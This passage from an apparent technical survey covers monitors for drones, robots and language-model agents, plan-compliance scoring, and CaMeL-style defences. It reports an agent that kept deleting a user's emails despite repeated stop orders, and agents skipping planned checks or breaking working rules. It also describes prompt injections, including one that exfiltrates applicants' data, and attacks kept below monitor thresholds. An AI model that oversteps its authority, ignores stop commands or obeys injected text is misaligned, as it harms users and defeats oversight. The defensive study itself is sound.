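The monitor averages the squared difference between predicted and measured values over a time window and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The model reacts slightly later than the real vehicle in a turn, so the researchers made the window as long as the longest such lag in normal missions. They set the threshold at the largest error in those missions. For one quadcopter, the window was 2.6 seconds and the threshold was 91. When a window ends, the monitor clears the total and restarts the model from the measured state.

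Choi and colleagues tested eleven combinations of vehicle and control software, including quadcopters, a six-rotor drone and ground rovers. Four of the vehicles were real and the others simulated. The monitor raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions per combination. In another 20 missions per combination, it detected every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. The researchers imitated the attacks in software by altering sensor readings, motor signals or controller settings. On a real quadcopter, false rotation readings caused an alarm after 0.1 seconds, but a corrupted controller setting took 1.1 seconds because its effect built up gradually. The tests did not include a response to the alarm, and the quadcopter with the false readings crashed.

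With 20 missions of each kind, the actual rates of false alarms and misses for any one vehicle could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The attacks were also large. Since the monitor averages squared errors, a steady roll angle error of up to 9.5° (the square root of 91) can continue indefinitely without exceeding a threshold of 91.

### A better model and a tighter threshold

Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, replaced the linear model with standard nonlinear equations of motion. For a quadcopter's vertical acceleration, the equation is

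a = (T/m) cos φ cos θ − g,

where T is the thrust of the rotors, m the mass, φ and θ the sideways and forward tilt, and g gravity. If the thrust equals the drone's weight, a level drone stays at its height. Tilted by 30° in one direction, it accelerates downwards at 1.3 m/s² and loses about 0.7 m in the first second. A linear model fitted around level flight predicts no loss of height at all. Its threshold must be high enough to ignore this error in every sharp turn, so it also ignores false altitude readings of the same size. The nonlinear model predicts the loss, which allows a lower threshold without more false alarms.

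Software estimated each drone's mass, thrust factor and other constants from recorded flights. A Kalman filter for nonlinear models then predicted each sensor reading, and a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test added up the absolute differences between predicted and actual readings. Unlike the earlier monitor, a CUSUM has no window that resets at fixed times, so an attacker cannot avoid detection by keeping the attack weak until the next reset.

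Quinonez and colleagues tested the method on an Intel drone, in a flight simulator and on a model car that followed a painted line. It took 0.2 seconds to detect false satellite positions and 0.1 seconds to detect a false camera image that shifted the car's line. It detected nearly all attacks that falsified the drone's gyroscope readings, with a false alarm rate below 2%. At a similar detection rate, their version of the method by Choi and colleagues had a false alarm rate of about 40%. Detecting smaller attacks requires a lower threshold, so this result is consistent with the earlier perfect results. The two methods differ in both the model and the test, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

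In another test, simulated attackers kept their false altitude readings just below the threshold for 20 seconds. The drone with the linear model crashed, while the one with the nonlinear model drifted slightly and returned to its height when the attack ended.

Wind still caused a false alarm in a simulation, because the model did not include the effect of a gust on the drone. Quinonez and colleagues suggested adding a wind sensor and including its readings in the model, which prevented the false alarm in the simulation. The wind sensor is the same kind of remedy as the flow meter for thick liquid in the tank.

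### Robots without a written plan

The monitor by Choi and colleagues predicts readings from an explicit target set by the navigation software, and the one by Quinonez and colleagues predicts them from the motor and steering commands. Many newer robots have no such explicit target, and their motor commands alone do not show the intended result. In imitation learning, people operate a robot to demonstrate a task, and a neural network called a policy learns to act similarly. The policy receives camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first few, then the policy computes a new sequence. There is no list of steps for a monitor to compare with the record of the robot's movements. By contrast, the planning systems that Wertheim and Brafman reviewed choose among named skills and have a model of what each skill should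 achieve.

Residuals from joint sensors can still reveal a collision, but not most mistakes. If a robot picks up orange juice instead of apple juice, its gripper is closed and its sensors register a weight, as they should, so only a camera can show that it has the wrong bottle.

*ConditionNET* (Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) kept a list of named actions but used a network to learn their preconditions and effects from images. In PLANEX, a person had to write these down and a separate program had to test them. The network takes a camera image and a description of an action, such as "pick up the bottle", and classifies the image as showing the action's precondition, its effect, or neither. The monitor compares this classification with the one that the current phase of the action requires.

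Suppose a robot arm operates the tank by turning the valve handles, and has reached the last step, closing the inlet valve (C).

| Phase of C | Expected answer | What the camera shows | Network's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before turning | Precondition | Handle in the open position | Precondition | Continue |
| During turning | None | Handle halfway | Not used | No check |
| After turning | Effect | Handle in the closed position | Effect | Job done |
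| After turning | Effect | Handle still in the open position | Precondition | Try again |
| After turning | Effect | Handle broken off | Neither | Another recovery |

The last two rows both describe failures, but the network's output helps determine how the robot responds. In a demonstration, a person pushed the robot as it reached for a cloth. The network classified the precondition as still met, and the robot tried again and succeeded.

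Sliwowski and Lee recorded 406 successful and 138 failed demonstrations of a robot arm picking up, pouring, placing and wiping. They trained the network on 70% of these and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score for detecting failures was 0.97, compared with 0.87 for the best alternative. On 235 demonstrations by a different robot, the scores were 0.88 and 0.81. Both tests used robots and skills the network had seen during training, and they found it worked poorly with new robots.

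The monitor does not check for failures in the middle of an action, which can delay an alarm. When a person pulled the robot during pouring and caused a spill, the network's output changed to "neither" immediately, but the monitor did not act on it until the pouring phase ended. To reduce false alarms, the researchers also made the monitor wait for eight suspicious images in a row before reacting. They did not report how many false alarms remained.

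### Scoring how unusual a situation is

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented a monitor that learns what successful robot work looks like and scores each later moment by how much it differs. The monitor uses neither named actions nor examples of failure. They argued that robots can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all.

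The best score came from a network trained to turn observations from successful demonstrations into numbers that follow a bell curve around zero. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce numbers far from zero, and the score is the sum of their squares. A second score is the difference between the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and the other trained to match the first one's output on the demonstrations. The difference is large in unfamiliar situations because the second network matches the first poorly there.

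An older method, STAC, compares successive plans. If a policy computes its next 16 movements but carries out only eight before computing 16 more, the two plans overlap by eight movements. A large disagreement over those eight suggests that the policy is erratic. This is the closest equivalent to comparing a plan with what came next, but a policy that consistently makes the wrong movement gets a low score because its plans agree with each other. STAC was also slow in the tests, where it needed 256 samples of the next movements and took 1.45 seconds at each step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the best learned score.

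### Setting a threshold from successful runs

These scores have no natural units and rarely follow a bell curve, so a limit of three standard deviations would have an unknown false alarm rate. Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming any particular distribution. For example, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses the highest score from any of 19 successful runs as its threshold.

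The next successful run brings the total to 20. If all 20 took place under the same conditions, each is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the chance that the new run exceeds all the others and causes a false alarm is at most 5%. With n earlier successful runs, the lowest false alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). The last column of the table assumes that a robot completes 200 successful runs a day.

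| Guaranteed false alarm rate | Successful runs needed | False alarms at 200 good runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Up to 20 a day |
| 5% | 19 | Up to 10 a day |
| 1% | 99 | Up to 2 a day |
| 0.1% | 999 | Up to 1 every 5 days |

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the researchers might have recorded. Some sets happen to contain only low scores, which makes the threshold too low. The chance that none of the 19 runs scores in the top tenth is 0.9¹⁹, or 14%, so about one threshold in seven has a true false alarm rate above 10%.

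Conformal calibration guarantees a monitor's false alarm rate but not its miss rate. Whether the monitor detects failures depends entirely on the score. For example, a monitor that gave each run a random number as its score would have the guaranteed false alarm rate of 5% but would miss 95% of failures.

Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary during a run, since some moments in a task are naturally less predictable than others. They divided the successful runs into two groups. The first gave the average score μ(t) at each time t and a scale s(t) for its usual variation. For each run in the second group, they calculated the largest excess over the average,

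D = max over t of [score(t) − μ(t)] / s(t).

They chose h so that 95% of these values were below it, which made the threshold μ(t) + h·s(t). In one simulated task, successful runs took 151 time steps on average. STAC raised its alarm after 119 steps with this varying threshold and after 352 with a constant one.

### When conditions change

The simulated tasks were placing a square nut on a rod, passing a hammer between two arms, moving a can and assembling a frame. Xu and colleagues tested one type of policy in 1,000 normal runs of each task and in 2,000 runs in which the camera moved 10 cm partway through. Two real robot arms folded a towel and cleaned up a spill, in sets of 20 or 50 runs.

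They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. The best-performing score in each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that the monitor detected 57% of failures. An engineer who must choose a score beforehand should expect lower accuracy, because these averages use the best score chosen after each test. However, the alarms were often well timed. In one run, the score jumped as the nut slipped from the gripper.

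The researchers also changed the scene in the tests on real robots. They gave the cleaning robot a green towel, though its demonstrations had included only white and grey ones. They crumpled the towel that the other robot had to fold and put a blue spatula beside it. Most of the scores did worse with thresholds from normal runs, and in some tests the monitor flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. One of the cleaning policies still succeeded in 76% of 50 runs with the green towel.

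The guarantee no longer held because the new runs came from different conditions than the old ones. Xu and colleagues partly defended the alarms, noting that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures.

They also tried setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed scene, which helped. But this requires successful runs in each new situation, and the robot has none at first. For the crumpled towel, they had only 13 successful runs to set the width of the band. Even using the highest of 13 values can only guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 14, or about 7%, so they could not guarantee the intended 5%.

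### Reading a policy's internal features

Vision-language-action models are policies that follow written instructions and routinely attempt tasks they were not trained on, so a monitor that treats every unfamiliar task as a failure would be useless for them. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from both successful and failed attempts and uses the model's internal activations instead of the camera image.

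At each step, the detector takes the output of the model's last internal layer, and a small network converts it into a value between 0 and 1. One version adds up these values during the run. The researchers labelled each training run only as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong. They had noticed that one model's internal features moved into the same region when it was failing, even in different tasks. After a robot dropped a pot, for example, the features entered this region.

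The researchers tested three such models in simulation and one on a real robot arm, where they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. They kept some tasks out of training to see whether the detector worked on new ones. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success (50% for random guessing).

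| Detector | Simulated tasks seen in training | New simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features, values added up | 81% | 78% |
| Best simple distance between features | 81% | 74% |
| Best score of Xu and colleagues, adapted | 80% | 71% |
| Two-network score, adapted | 75% | 66% |

On familiar tasks, most of the detectors were about equally good. On new tasks, the scores designed to measure unfamiliarity lost about nine percentage points, while the new detector lost only three. This supports the view that failure shows signs that unfamiliarity alone does not explain. But when comparing a successful attempt with a failed one, even the best detector rated the successful one as more likely to fail in 22% of pairs.

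The detector added less than a millisecond to each step. *SAFE* reports that, in simulation, the detector could raise alarms early in a run, potentially before the point at which people judged that the robot had failed. The conformal guarantee does not limit false alarms here because the researchers set the thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones.

### Whether replanning raises success

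An alarm is most useful if the robot can correct its mistake. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026) surveys robots in which a general-purpose model plans actions, watches the results and changes its decisions. After pulling on a drawer, such a robot can look again and decide whether to reach inside or pull once more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controls a robot arm this way without training on the specific tasks. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, it succeeded 22.5% of the time, versus 19.3% for the best trained policy in the comparison and 6.9% for π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model.

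The systems differ in much more than their use of feedback, so this result does not show that replanning raised success. A fair test would run the same model with and without feedback.

Other robots use a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, predicts the results of possible actions and chooses those that should bring the scene closest to a goal image. Qin and colleagues describe τ₀-WM, which scores several predicted futures by their progress and refines its actions if the first candidates look unreliable. Both systems make these comparisons before the robot acts, so the comparisons can improve a plan but cannot detect that the gripper has slipped.

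A world model can also serve as a monitor if a program compares its prediction with the next camera image. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* compares this prediction error with other scores, using 320 failed and 80 successful runs. The researchers applied the detectors to recordings, so the test measures detection but not recovery.

The benefit of replanning after an alarm is uncertain because a more reliable robot needs a more accurate monitor to gain from it. As a rough illustration, suppose a monitor detects 57% of failures, has a false alarm rate of 5%, and stops the robot at every alarm for a second attempt that succeeds half the time. A robot that succeeds in 60% of runs would improve to 70%. One that succeeds in 90% would improve only to 91%, and one that succeeds in 95% would fall to 94%, because false alarms would ruin more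 runs than correct alarms saved.

### Unusual, unsuccessful and unsafe

Most of these detectors treat a departure from past success as a sign of failure, but the green towel example shows that a departure can be harmless. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) first uses a conformal threshold to find unusual images. A vision-language model then discards harmless changes and keeps those that threaten the task.

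The opposite error, a low score for a wrong action, is harder to correct. A policy copies its demonstrators, so if they always left the tank's inlet valve slightly open, that position counts as normal and gets a low score. Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Such a score would not detect a visible error like choosing the wrong bottle of juice.

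Failing at a task is also different from causing harm. The next table gives the likely verdicts on four events as the robot arm fills the tank with solvent.

| Event | Is it unusual? | Does it threaten the task? | Is it dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new poster hangs behind the tank | Yes | No | No |
| The arm misses the valve handle before filling starts | Yes | Yes | No |
| The valve stays slightly open, as in the demonstrations | No | No | Yes, if the level creeps up to the opening |
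| Solvent drips onto the floor while the tank fills normally | Yes | No | Yes |

A monitor that detects unusual events would flag the poster and miss the valve. Filtering out events that don't threaten the task would remove the alarm about the poster, but also the one about the solvent on the floor, which PLANEX would have ignored for the same reason. To keep the solvent alarm, the filter must also check whether an event could hurt somebody, and a person has to decide what counts as harm.

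## Whether language-model agents follow their plans, 2025 to 2026

Language-model agents usually have a written plan to compare with their actions, unlike robots that learn from demonstrations. The model in such an agent only produces text. Some of that text is tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format, for example to read a file or run a command. Software around the model carries out each call, adds the result to the text so far and returns everything to the model, which writes the next call. The plan is part of the same text, and either a developer put it in the prompt or the model wrote it before starting work.

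A factory controller executes its program line by line, but nothing in this loop makes the next tool call follow the next line of the plan. *From Plan to Action* therefore calls such plans advisory. The model chooses each action from all the text it has received, and the plan's share of that text shrinks as file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning accumulate. If a language-model agent ran the tank, its prompt would list O, P, S and C, but the software would still open the drain (D) if the model wrote a call to do so.

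### Scoring compliance

*From Plan to Action* scores plan compliance with three ratios.

- Coverage is the share of planned steps that occur at all.
- Order is the share of planned steps that first occur in the right sequence.
- Fidelity is the number of kinds of step in the plan, divided by the number of kinds that are in the plan, the log or both.

The order score is the length of the longest increasing subsequence divided by the number of planned steps. The full sequence lists the position in the log where each planned step first occurs, in the order of the plan. Its longest increasing subsequence is the longest series of rising positions that can be formed by skipping others where necessary.

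In the tank record O, P, D, S, three of the four planned steps occur, so coverage is 0.75. They first occur at positions 1, 2 and 4, which rise throughout, so order is 3/4 = 0.75. The drain adds a fifth kind of step, so fidelity is 4/5 = 0.80. The overall score is the geometric mean:

(0.75 × 0.75 × 0.80)^(1/3) ≈ 0.77.

This is close to the alignment fitness of 0.75 for the same record. A geometric mean limits how far a good ratio can make up for a bad one, and it is zero if any ratio is zero. The next table gives the score for other versions of the job.

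| Record | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O, P, S (valve left open) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| P, O, S, C (pump starts against a closed valve) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| O, P, D, S, C (drain opened) | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| O, P, S at 0.86 m, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| O, P, S, C, O (valve opened again at the end) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An omitted step lowers both coverage and order. Like standard alignment fitness, the score therefore ranks leaving the valve open as worse than opening the drain, contrary to the hazard study. The score also leaves out values and times and uses only the first occurrence of each step, so a job that ends with the valve open can still score 1.

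### Coding agents with a developer's plan

The study applied this score to 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read and change software. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. A program assigned each action to a phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people on a sample of 320 actions.

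The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small model specialised in coding. Each worked under eight plan settings.

| Plan in the prompt | Tasks solved, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | – |
| No plan | Fewer for all four models |
| No reproduction phase | Fewer for all four, often by more than with no plan |
| No validation phase | Many fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
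| Existing tests added at the start and end | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, and fewer still for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary added at the end | Many fewer for DeepSeek-R1, little change for the others |
| Patch before reproduction | Moderately fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, little change for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan, repeated every five steps | More for all four |

A plan can help even when agents follow it loosely. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance of the four models under the standard plan, yet its performance fell the most when the plan was removed. An incomplete plan can also make agents less likely to take a useful step. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only the reproduction phase. They followed the incomplete plan and solved fewer tasks, which in Reason's terms is a mistake in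 the plan rather than a slip in carrying it out.

Broken runs distort some of these comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed tool calls on 349 tasks when the plan lacked a reproduction phase and on 413 when it included a summary, which accounts for much of its decline.

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032) had significantly higher compliance in solved runs than in unsolved ones. The difference for DeepSeek-V3 was in the same direction but could easily be chance (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely in unsolved runs, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.285). It tended to skip the reproduction phase on easy bugs and follow the whole plan on hard ones, so its high compliance was partly a sign of a difficult task.

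A significant difference can still be too small to be useful. The next table shows average compliance in the runs with reminders.

| Model | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

For the first three models, a monitor that used the score to predict failure would gain very little.

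The fidelity ratio also penalised useful work. Devstral-small's fidelity in these runs was about 0.80 because it ran the projects' existing tests, which the plan did not mention. The tank controller that opened the drain had the same score. When the plan included those tests, average fidelity was 1.00 for every model. Almost everything the ratio had counted as out of plan was therefore a practice that *From Plan to Action* recommends.

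Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of tasks whose solutions the models are less likely to have seen in training. Some agents kept searching and patching without reaching validation. But these results come from 31 tasks, chosen because at least one of the models could solve them with the standard plan. The study concludes that compliance is useful as a signal during a run but should not be a target in itself.

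### Plans that agents announce themselves

An agent may depart from a developer's plan because a different method suits the model better. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on plans the agents had written themselves. The agent first chose one of four planning styles and wrote a plan for the task. The plan then went into the prompt of an ordinary agent loop.

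After each run, a program checked whether the agent had followed its plan. It removed any text in the plan that didn't describe an action, then tried to match each remaining step to an action in the log. A run passed only if every step had a match and the matches came in the declared order. Extra actions in between did not count against it.

Oota and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks. They report that 22 to 45% of runs kept the declared structure on three of them, except for Gemma's runs on SWE-bench Verified, where only 12% did. On the fourth, the web tasks of WebArena, 42 to 68% of runs kept it.

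Agents followed longer plans less reliably. The table gives the range across the three models, and the last column shows the expected result if agents had an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step as planned.

| Steps in the plan | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Web tasks (Mind2Web) | Bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | If each step has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 37–50% | 25–39% | 13–26% | 37% |
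| 6–7 | 5–21% | 13–31% | 4–16% | 23% |
| 8–10 | 0–1% | 9–13% | 6–21% | 13% |
| More than 10 | 0% | 4–11% | 0–4% | 7% |

The web tasks fit the last column well. A rule that fails a run for one missed step will fail more long plans than short ones, even if agents are equally likely to miss any step. The fall is much steeper for the household tasks, so something else made long plans harder to follow there. This may be the limit of 24 actions per task, which leaves few actions to complete a long plan after a few detours.

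### How strict the rule should be

The all-or-nothing rule sometimes overstates deviation. One planning style lists alternatives, such as "if the tomato is in the fridge" and "if the tomato is on the countertop". An agent that finds the tomato on the countertop has no reason to carry out the fridge branch, but the rule requires every step. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4's plans of this kind averaged about 17 steps, and none passed. Such plans were too rare to explain the overall result, but they contributed to the zeros for the longest plans.

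The rule can also penalise an agent for skipping a step that has become unnecessary. PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey, would skip opening a valve that was already open. A comparison based only on whether the planned action was taken would count this as a failure.

Requiring a single order may also be too strict. *LoopsBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on long projects, accepts any order that respects the dependencies between tasks. If the tank plan also included checking that the drain is shut, the controller could check the drain before or after opening the inlet valve, but it would have to do both before starting the pump.

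The rule is lenient in other respects. It allows extra actions, so the record O, P, D, S, C would pass despite the open drain. It also matches commands without checking their effects, so a command to close the valve would count even if the valve jammed.

Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35 between the two people, and 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each of them. The program therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. These values suggest that "the agent followed its plan" is too vague a standard to support a precise percentage. They do not show whether the rule is too strict, because kappa does not indicate the direction of disagreements.

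### Skipped checks and useful changes

Both studies counted solved tasks and did not measure harm. An agent that fixes a bug without testing the fix can still solve its task. The models tested were also weaker than the best models of late 2026.

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on building 3D browser games from an empty folder, which typically took several hours. A language model judged whether sampled actions from each quarter of a run followed the initial plan. On the largest games, GPT-6 Astra followed its plan in every sampled action. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate fell from 100% at the start to 91% in the last quarter, when Kimi K3's was still 99%.

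These models appear to keep to their plans much better, but the measure is also easier to satisfy. It is the share of actions that fit the plan, whereas under the earlier rule a run passed only if it completed every step. An agent that carried out 98% of steps as planned would complete only 82% of ten-step plans without a miss.

Nearly all of GPT-6.1 Sol's off-plan work still served the goal, and it was typically work on additions approved after the plan was written. The initial plan was out of date, like a drone's planned route after its authorisation changes in flight. People who played the games without knowing which model had built them liked the two GPT models' games about equally.

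In the first quarter of the largest builds, all of Kimi K3's sampled actions followed the plan, but only 84.5% served the task as instructed. Over full runs, most of its lapses were breaches of rules about how to work, such as starting to write code when asked only to plan. Code written too soon can still match the plan, so checking plan adherence does not reveal the breach. The equivalent in the hazard study is filling the tank ten minutes early, while a cleaner is still inside.

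A departure from a plan matters more when a person has approved the plan. Coding tools now offer a "plan mode", in which the agent studies the code, drafts a plan and waits for a person to accept it. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) compared the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex with their own system, also called Waypoint. The system lets people comment on individual parts of a plan and add criteria for success, and it tells the agent to record evidence that it has met them. Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in a plan mode and one in Waypoint, and agents then carried out all 32 plans without supervision.

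All 32 programs passed every test of the requested features. But the developers had also added 51 requirements of their own that could be traced from the accepted plans to the results, and the agents fulfilled only 42. They fulfilled 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan modes and 31 of 33 with Waypoint. The samples are small and the two sets of requirements differed, so Waypoint may not account for the whole difference. Review and revision averaged 18 minutes with Waypoint, compared with 8 in plan mode.

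Six of the seven requirements that agents neglected in plan mode concerned planned tests, final verification or delivery in stages. Most of the models in *From Plan to Action* likewise tended to skip the test that reproduces the bug. Skipping a check usually has no visible consequence, because most work is sound without it. For example, a tank controller could skip checking that the tank is empty and still fill it correctly hundreds of times. Comparing the log with the plan would reveal the omission, but testing the result would not.

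Such a comparison depends on what people agreed to. Felder and colleagues also interviewed ten software practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they did not fully understand. An agent can follow such a plan closely and still do something its user would have rejected.

### Making the plan binding

Software can also force an agent to follow a plan, which prevents some deviations instead of measuring them. Oota and colleagues built a separate program to carry out each of their four planning styles. The table gives the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 solved.

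| How the plan was carried out | Household tasks | Bug fixes | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in the prompt only | 48% | 36% | 47% |
| Fixed plan, no changes allowed | 56% | 37% | 37% |
| One step at a time, with replanning | 63% | 40% | 39% |
| Subgoals handed to separate workers | 84% | 44% | 54% |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 92% | 40% | 58% |
| Style chosen by the agent for each task | 72% | 42% | 46% |

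The share of household tasks solved rose from 48% with the advisory plan to 92% with the best of four styles, but that style was identified after the test and gets about three attempts per task. Repetition explains only a small part of the gain, since three attempts without a plan, with the best chosen by the same method, solved 53%. On bug fixes, repeated attempts without a plan did as well as the style that tries several plans.

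Holding the agent to one fixed plan is the purest form of enforcement, and its benefit was much smaller. The agent solved eight percentage points more of the household tasks than it did with an advisory plan, but ten points fewer of the WebArena tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the agent divide up a task or try again.

An agent forced to follow its plan in order may also fail to finish it. With a limit of 24 actions, DeepSeek-V4 completed every step of its fixed plan in 59% of the household tasks. A tank controller under the same limit could carry out O, P and S correctly and then stop with the valve still open.

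A less rigid approach is to block the agent only when it skips certain steps. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which inspects each action before the agent carries it out. If the agent tries to patch code it has not yet located, or to submit a patch without testing it, LivePlan rejects the action and returns advice. It rejects at most five actions in a row, so that repeated rejections cannot stall the run. For less serious problems, such as a long search, it gives advice but lets the agent continue.

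The advice often comes from a stronger model. The next table separates its contribution on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro.

| Model doing the work | No monitor | Monitor with standard messages | Monitor with advice from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22% | 25% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 19% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 54% | 58% |

Compliance rose along with success, but the middle column suggests that the monitor's rules alone account for less than half of the gain. The stronger model gave advice in 83 to 94% of these runs. That is too often for an alarm meant for human operators, but acceptable for an assistant whose advice uses few resources and is usually harmless.

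### Fixing the steps before reading untrusted data

Enforcing an agent's plan has a clearer purpose when someone is trying to change what the agent does. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. The model receives these instructions in the same text as the user's request and the plan, so it may follow them.

CaMeL, which *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) credits to Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), sets the steps before any untrusted text arrives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model, the planner, receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program containing every tool call that may be needed. A second model extracts or summarises information from the untrusted documents but cannot use the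 tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check security policies before each call.

Suppose the tank's target level is in a maintenance note that an outsider could have edited. The planner writes a program that has the second model find the level in the note, then opens the valve, starts the pump, stops it at that level and closes the valve. If someone has added "open the drain" to the note, the drain stays closed because the program contains no call to open it. The note can affect which of the program's existing branches the software takes, but cannot add a new one.

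The note can still change the data. If it gives the level as 0.95 m, the controller carries out the right four steps and the tank overflows. Neither a plan that fixes the sequence of actions nor a score that checks only that sequence catches the changed value. Preventing the overflow requires a policy, such as refusing any level above 0.80 m that comes from an untrusted source.

A system can also go wrong while every agent follows its own plan. In one of the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applications. A coordinating agent obtained the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a third agent, which could send messages. All three used CaMeL. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the summary, and the third agent's planner treated it as part of a trusted request and wrote a program that also emailed the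 applicants' details to an outside address. Comparing each agent's actions with its program would have revealed no deviation, because the attack had changed the third agent's plan.

The researchers fixed this by passing trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents in separate channels, so that a planner never reads the data. In a benchmark of multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with separate channels. The researchers switched off the security policies, so these results reflect only the fixed steps and the separation of data.

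This protection makes agents less useful, because the planner must anticipate what the documents will contain. It cannot write a full program for a request such as "do what this email asks", because the steps depend on text it is not allowed to see. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that the loss of usefulness tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest. In the tank example, a better planner might foresee a surge in the supply and include a branch that opens the drain. Without that branch, the controller would keep following its four steps as the liquid rose towards the rim.

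Few users have complained about that kind of rigidity so far. Of the failures Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, only 35 involved an agent that did not adapt when circumstances changed, far fewer than involved a departure from the expected course. But most of today's agents are free to depart from their plans, so such complaints could become more common if more agents are bound to theirs.

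## Agents that go beyond what was authorised, 2025 to 2026

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts about the incident and described a screenshot of the conversation, in which the agent said it would delete everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and she told it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, hundreds of emails were lost.

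According to Yue, the same routine had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens earlier text because a model can read only a limited amount at once. This removed the instruction to wait.

Comparing the agent's actions with its latest plan would have revealed nothing wrong, because it was deleting what it had said it would delete. The right comparison was with what Yue had authorised.

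Comparing an agent's actions with its plan and comparing them with its permission also give different results in the tank example. Suppose a language-model agent runs the controls, and the operator asks it to fill the tank to 0.80 m and to check with them before opening the drain. If the agent reads the level sensor twice, it departs from the four-step plan but stays within its permission. If it writes a flush into its own plan and opens the drain without asking, it follows the plan but exceeds its permission. If it never closes the inlet valve (C), it departs from the plan without taking any forbidden action. A monitor that checks only the actions an agent takes will therefore miss omitted steps, which a comparison with the plan would catch.

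Ordinary software enforces permissions through access rights, such as a rule that a program can read a folder but not change it. Access rights work poorly for a request like Yue's. She could have withheld the right to delete emails, but the agent would have needed it as soon as she approved its suggestions. The limit existed only in a sentence, so a monitor would have had to store and interpret that sentence.

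### Measuring how often agents overstep

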